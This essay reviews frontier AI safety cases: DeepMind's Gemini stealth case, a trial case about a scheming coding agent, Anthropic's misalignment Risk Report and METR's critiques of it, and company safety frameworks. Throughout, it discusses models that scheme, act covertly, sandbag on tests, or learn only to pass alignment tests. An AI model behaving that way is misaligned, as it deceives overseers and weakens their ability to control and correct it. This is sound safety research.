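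DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or case studies behind this premise, and they looked for cases where people had caused severe harm without needing stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over 460 million dollars.

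The Knight Capital loss and the CrowdStrike update were both accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could get a harmful change approved. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold, which includes losses above 1 billion dollars. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, but CrowdStrike's update is enough to contradict the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

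If severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, an AI system that fails the stealth tests may still be dangerous. The case would then depend entirely on the tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers found that DeepMind's sources did not establish how much situational awareness a system would need to cause severe harm. In Ord and colleagues' scheme, these doubts concern the model of how harm could occur, and more accurate tests of Gemini would not reduce them.

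The reviewers were also unsure what the case covered. It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not specify whether the claim was about the language model alone or also about the tools and memory people might connect to it. It also did not describe what would invalidate the case, even though its developers were working to improve many of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the case.

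The reviewers went through every step of the argument and listed the defeaters that DeepMind had not resolved. They also found no analysis of how much confidence the case needed. Without one, nobody can judge whether the remaining defeaters are acceptable. In other industries, the required confidence depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people are exposed to it and how easily someone could intervene. The reviewers' own rough assessment suggested that DeepMind's case needed high confidence, particularly if Google used the model in products such as Search or Android.

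Some of the reviewers' complaints were only that DeepMind had broken the rules of their preferred notation, which has little bearing on whether Gemini is dangerous. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. The gaps in the case would be much more worrying if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment.

### When the claim is one in 10,000

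Barrett, Bloomfield and four others later wrote their own trial safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They considered the danger that the agent might be scheming and write harmful code.

Consider a claim slightly weaker than the case's own limit of 1 in 20,000: the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below one in 10,000. Suppose the argument for it has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and that harm would follow in 10 percent of the cases where it is. The risk is then at most

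P(X) = (0.0001 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

The possibility of a flaw adds a one in 1,000 risk of harm, which is ten times the claimed limit. To bring the added risk down to one in 10,000, the company would have to lower the chance of a flaw to one in 1,000 or ensure that only 1 percent of flaws would lead to harm. A last-resort control, such as a mechanical limit on how hard a robot can push, might limit harm in this way even if nobody could find the flaw.

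Many companies may also rely on the same argument. Barrett's team suggests that AI developers provide safety cases for their models, which customers could build into their own. This would save work and let more people check each case. But suppose 1,000 companies use the same case, and it has the 1 percent chance of a flaw described above. On average, such flaws would harm one company, the same as if each company had a separate argument. With a shared case, however, there is a 99 percent chance that no company is harmed and a 1 percent chance that about 100 are harmed at once.

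Limiting a claim to three months makes it easier to defend, because the system and its surroundings have less time to change. The trial case discusses three difficulties with this limit: the time it takes to respond to a detected problem, improvements in the AI during the period, and code already in products customers have bought. The third can matter a great deal, because if a robot ran the same code for five years and the risk stayed at one in 10,000 per quarter, the total risk would be about one in 500.

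Barrett's team was also concerned that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose that the person who approves a deployment state in writing what they do and don't understand about the case. Tests would check whether this person can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also record any unease, since a vague worry may lead to a specific defeater. The team has designed such tests but has not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

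### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Real risk assessments usually express doubt in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight main claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning harmful goals or behaviour that the company did not intend. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and has escaped notice. Four subclaims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments that tried to train models to behave badly, how the current models were trained, and tests of those models.

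Another claim considers what would happen if such misalignment existed anyway. It says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. This is a statement about P(X|¬A), and a fairly pessimistic one. For illustration, suppose "very unlikely" means 2 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent. The chance that such misalignment exists and that safeguards would not stop it is then

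0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008

or just under 1 percent. The risk of catastrophe would be lower, since a misaligned model may be unable or unwilling to cause one.

Anthropic also lists limitations that work like defeaters. Its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, may notice more often that they are being tested, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left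 out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This makes the report weak evidence even if everything in it is true. Suppose the methods would lead to a finding of "low risk" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high. A reader who begins with a 10 percent chance that the risk is high would still give it about 7.6 percent after reading the report:

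(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.076

As with a faulty proof of a true theorem, it is consistent to accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. Suppose a reviewer gives an argument only a 40 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, there is no risk. If it isn't, the models' limited abilities still keep the chance of catastrophe down to one in 1,000. The total risk is

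0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006

Suppose the company uses the same argument for a much more capable model, which has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe if the argument fails. The total rises to 0.06, a hundred times higher, although the argument is as good as before. The reviewer's agreement about the first model would therefore be little reason to trust the argument for the second.

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report shows where the outside confidence can come from. That report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that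 AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if this had been the only evidence. But it accepted the conclusion because, by the time it published the review in May, its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. This new evidence became available only after the model's release, so it could not have justified the release decision.

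The same pattern appears in METR's other reviews. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk of sabotage by the models was low but disputes one of Anthropic's core claims. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepts that the risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. A company that failed to notice that its models had crossed such a threshold would have less time to prepare for when limited capabilities no longer keep the risk low.

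The independence of these reviews also matters. For the October review, METR's team saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR much more access to internal data.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Developers can refute every defeater listed in a safety case and still miss a danger. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, April 2025) criticises the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for neglecting this possibility. MIRI published the essay, though it presents the views as the writers' own.

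Collman and his co-authors found that none of the five policies included a process for estimating probabilities or stated how much remaining risk was acceptable. The companies also made too little allowance for the chance that they would fail to anticipate a dangerous ability or to detect one that a model already had. To show the missing doubt, Collman and his co-authors inserted words such as "we believe" into the companies' sentences. "The standard is appropriate for our models" becomes "We believe the standard is appropriate for our models", which prompts readers to ask how often the company's beliefs are wrong.

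The best example from Collman and colleagues is Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI. The company's policy required a compelling case that no danger outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk, but it left out such AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues object that poor understanding of a danger is no reason to think it is small.

The omission can matter even if the company handles every listed danger well. Suppose it has identified five dangers and reduced the risk from each to one in 10,000, for a total of five in 10,000. A 1 percent chance that it has missed a serious danger, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in that case, adds another five in 10,000 and doubles the total.

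Collman and his co-authors also predict that honest estimates would show that the risks are unacceptable, and suspect that companies avoid numbers for this reason. Their evidence here is weaker. A missing estimate shows that a company hasn't justified its confidence, but the risk could still be low. Companies have also published more since then. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a separate claim that its list of threats is sufficient, which gives reviewers something specific to dispute.

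Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI researchers have adapted safety cases from other industries. In those industries, a safety case accompanies a system from the start of its design until its retirement, but most of the AI work addresses only whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the engines passed the final tests. They fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made.

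They also object that the cyberattack case Barrett's team used as an example gives no argument connecting its evidence to its claim that an AI poses no risk of novel attacks. A precise confidence figure would be of little use there, since a reader couldn't tell why the evidence supports the claim.

Records of how developers built a system would help most where tests may be misleading. For example, if a developer removed dangerous biological information from the training data, a model that hid its abilities during testing might still have less knowledge of weapons. That would lower P(X|¬A) for an argument that relied on the tests. The comparison with aircraft engines is limited, though, because engineers can often calculate how a design decision will affect an engine, while AI developers usually have to test a model to learn what a change in training has done.

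### Should confidence have a number?

In 2017 the safety researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and constructed counterexamples to several of them. They also doubted that the methods would be practical for large arguments, and found no empirical evidence that they were. Diemert and Weber's estimates of working time partly address the doubt about practicality, but they depend on assumed times for each judgement.

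Combining confidence in separate subclaims into a single figure can mislead. Suppose a case has ten subclaims, one for each way a system could kill someone, and an assessor has 99 percent confidence in nine of them and none in the tenth. Averaging gives 89 percent, which sounds reassuring even though nobody has reason to think the tenth danger is under control. Multiplying gives zero, which reflects the unsupported subclaim, but in a large case it also gives a low result when every subclaim is well supported.

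Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They check the logic first, so a case with an unsupported subclaim should fail before anyone calculates a number. This makes the number less dangerous, but most of the protection then comes from the logical check. They acknowledge that the number still depends on personal judgement.

They also point out that both words and numbers can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers correctly expressed serious concerns in words about the seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates.

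Collman and his co-authors want companies to publish a number, even if it is a guess, so that others can criticise it and the company can revise it. Barrett's team found it hard to produce credible figures, but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case by showing where the doubts were. On this view, the most useful result is a comparison of the sources of doubt. An assessor may not know whether the chance of a flaw is 1 percent or 5 percent, but may be confident that most of it comes from the assumption that tests showed the model's full abilities.

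To decide whether a risk is acceptable, someone has to defend at least a rough upper limit on it, not just a comparison, and the methods for doing so are still immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only show that the model learned in training to do well on those tests.

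In their safety cases, companies could start with predictions that can soon be checked, such as how many unauthorised actions monitors will find in the next three months, or how often an outside team will get past a safeguard. If a company was 95 percent confident in each of 20 such predictions and five turned out wrong, reviewers would have good reason to doubt its 95 percent confidence that a catastrophe will not happen.
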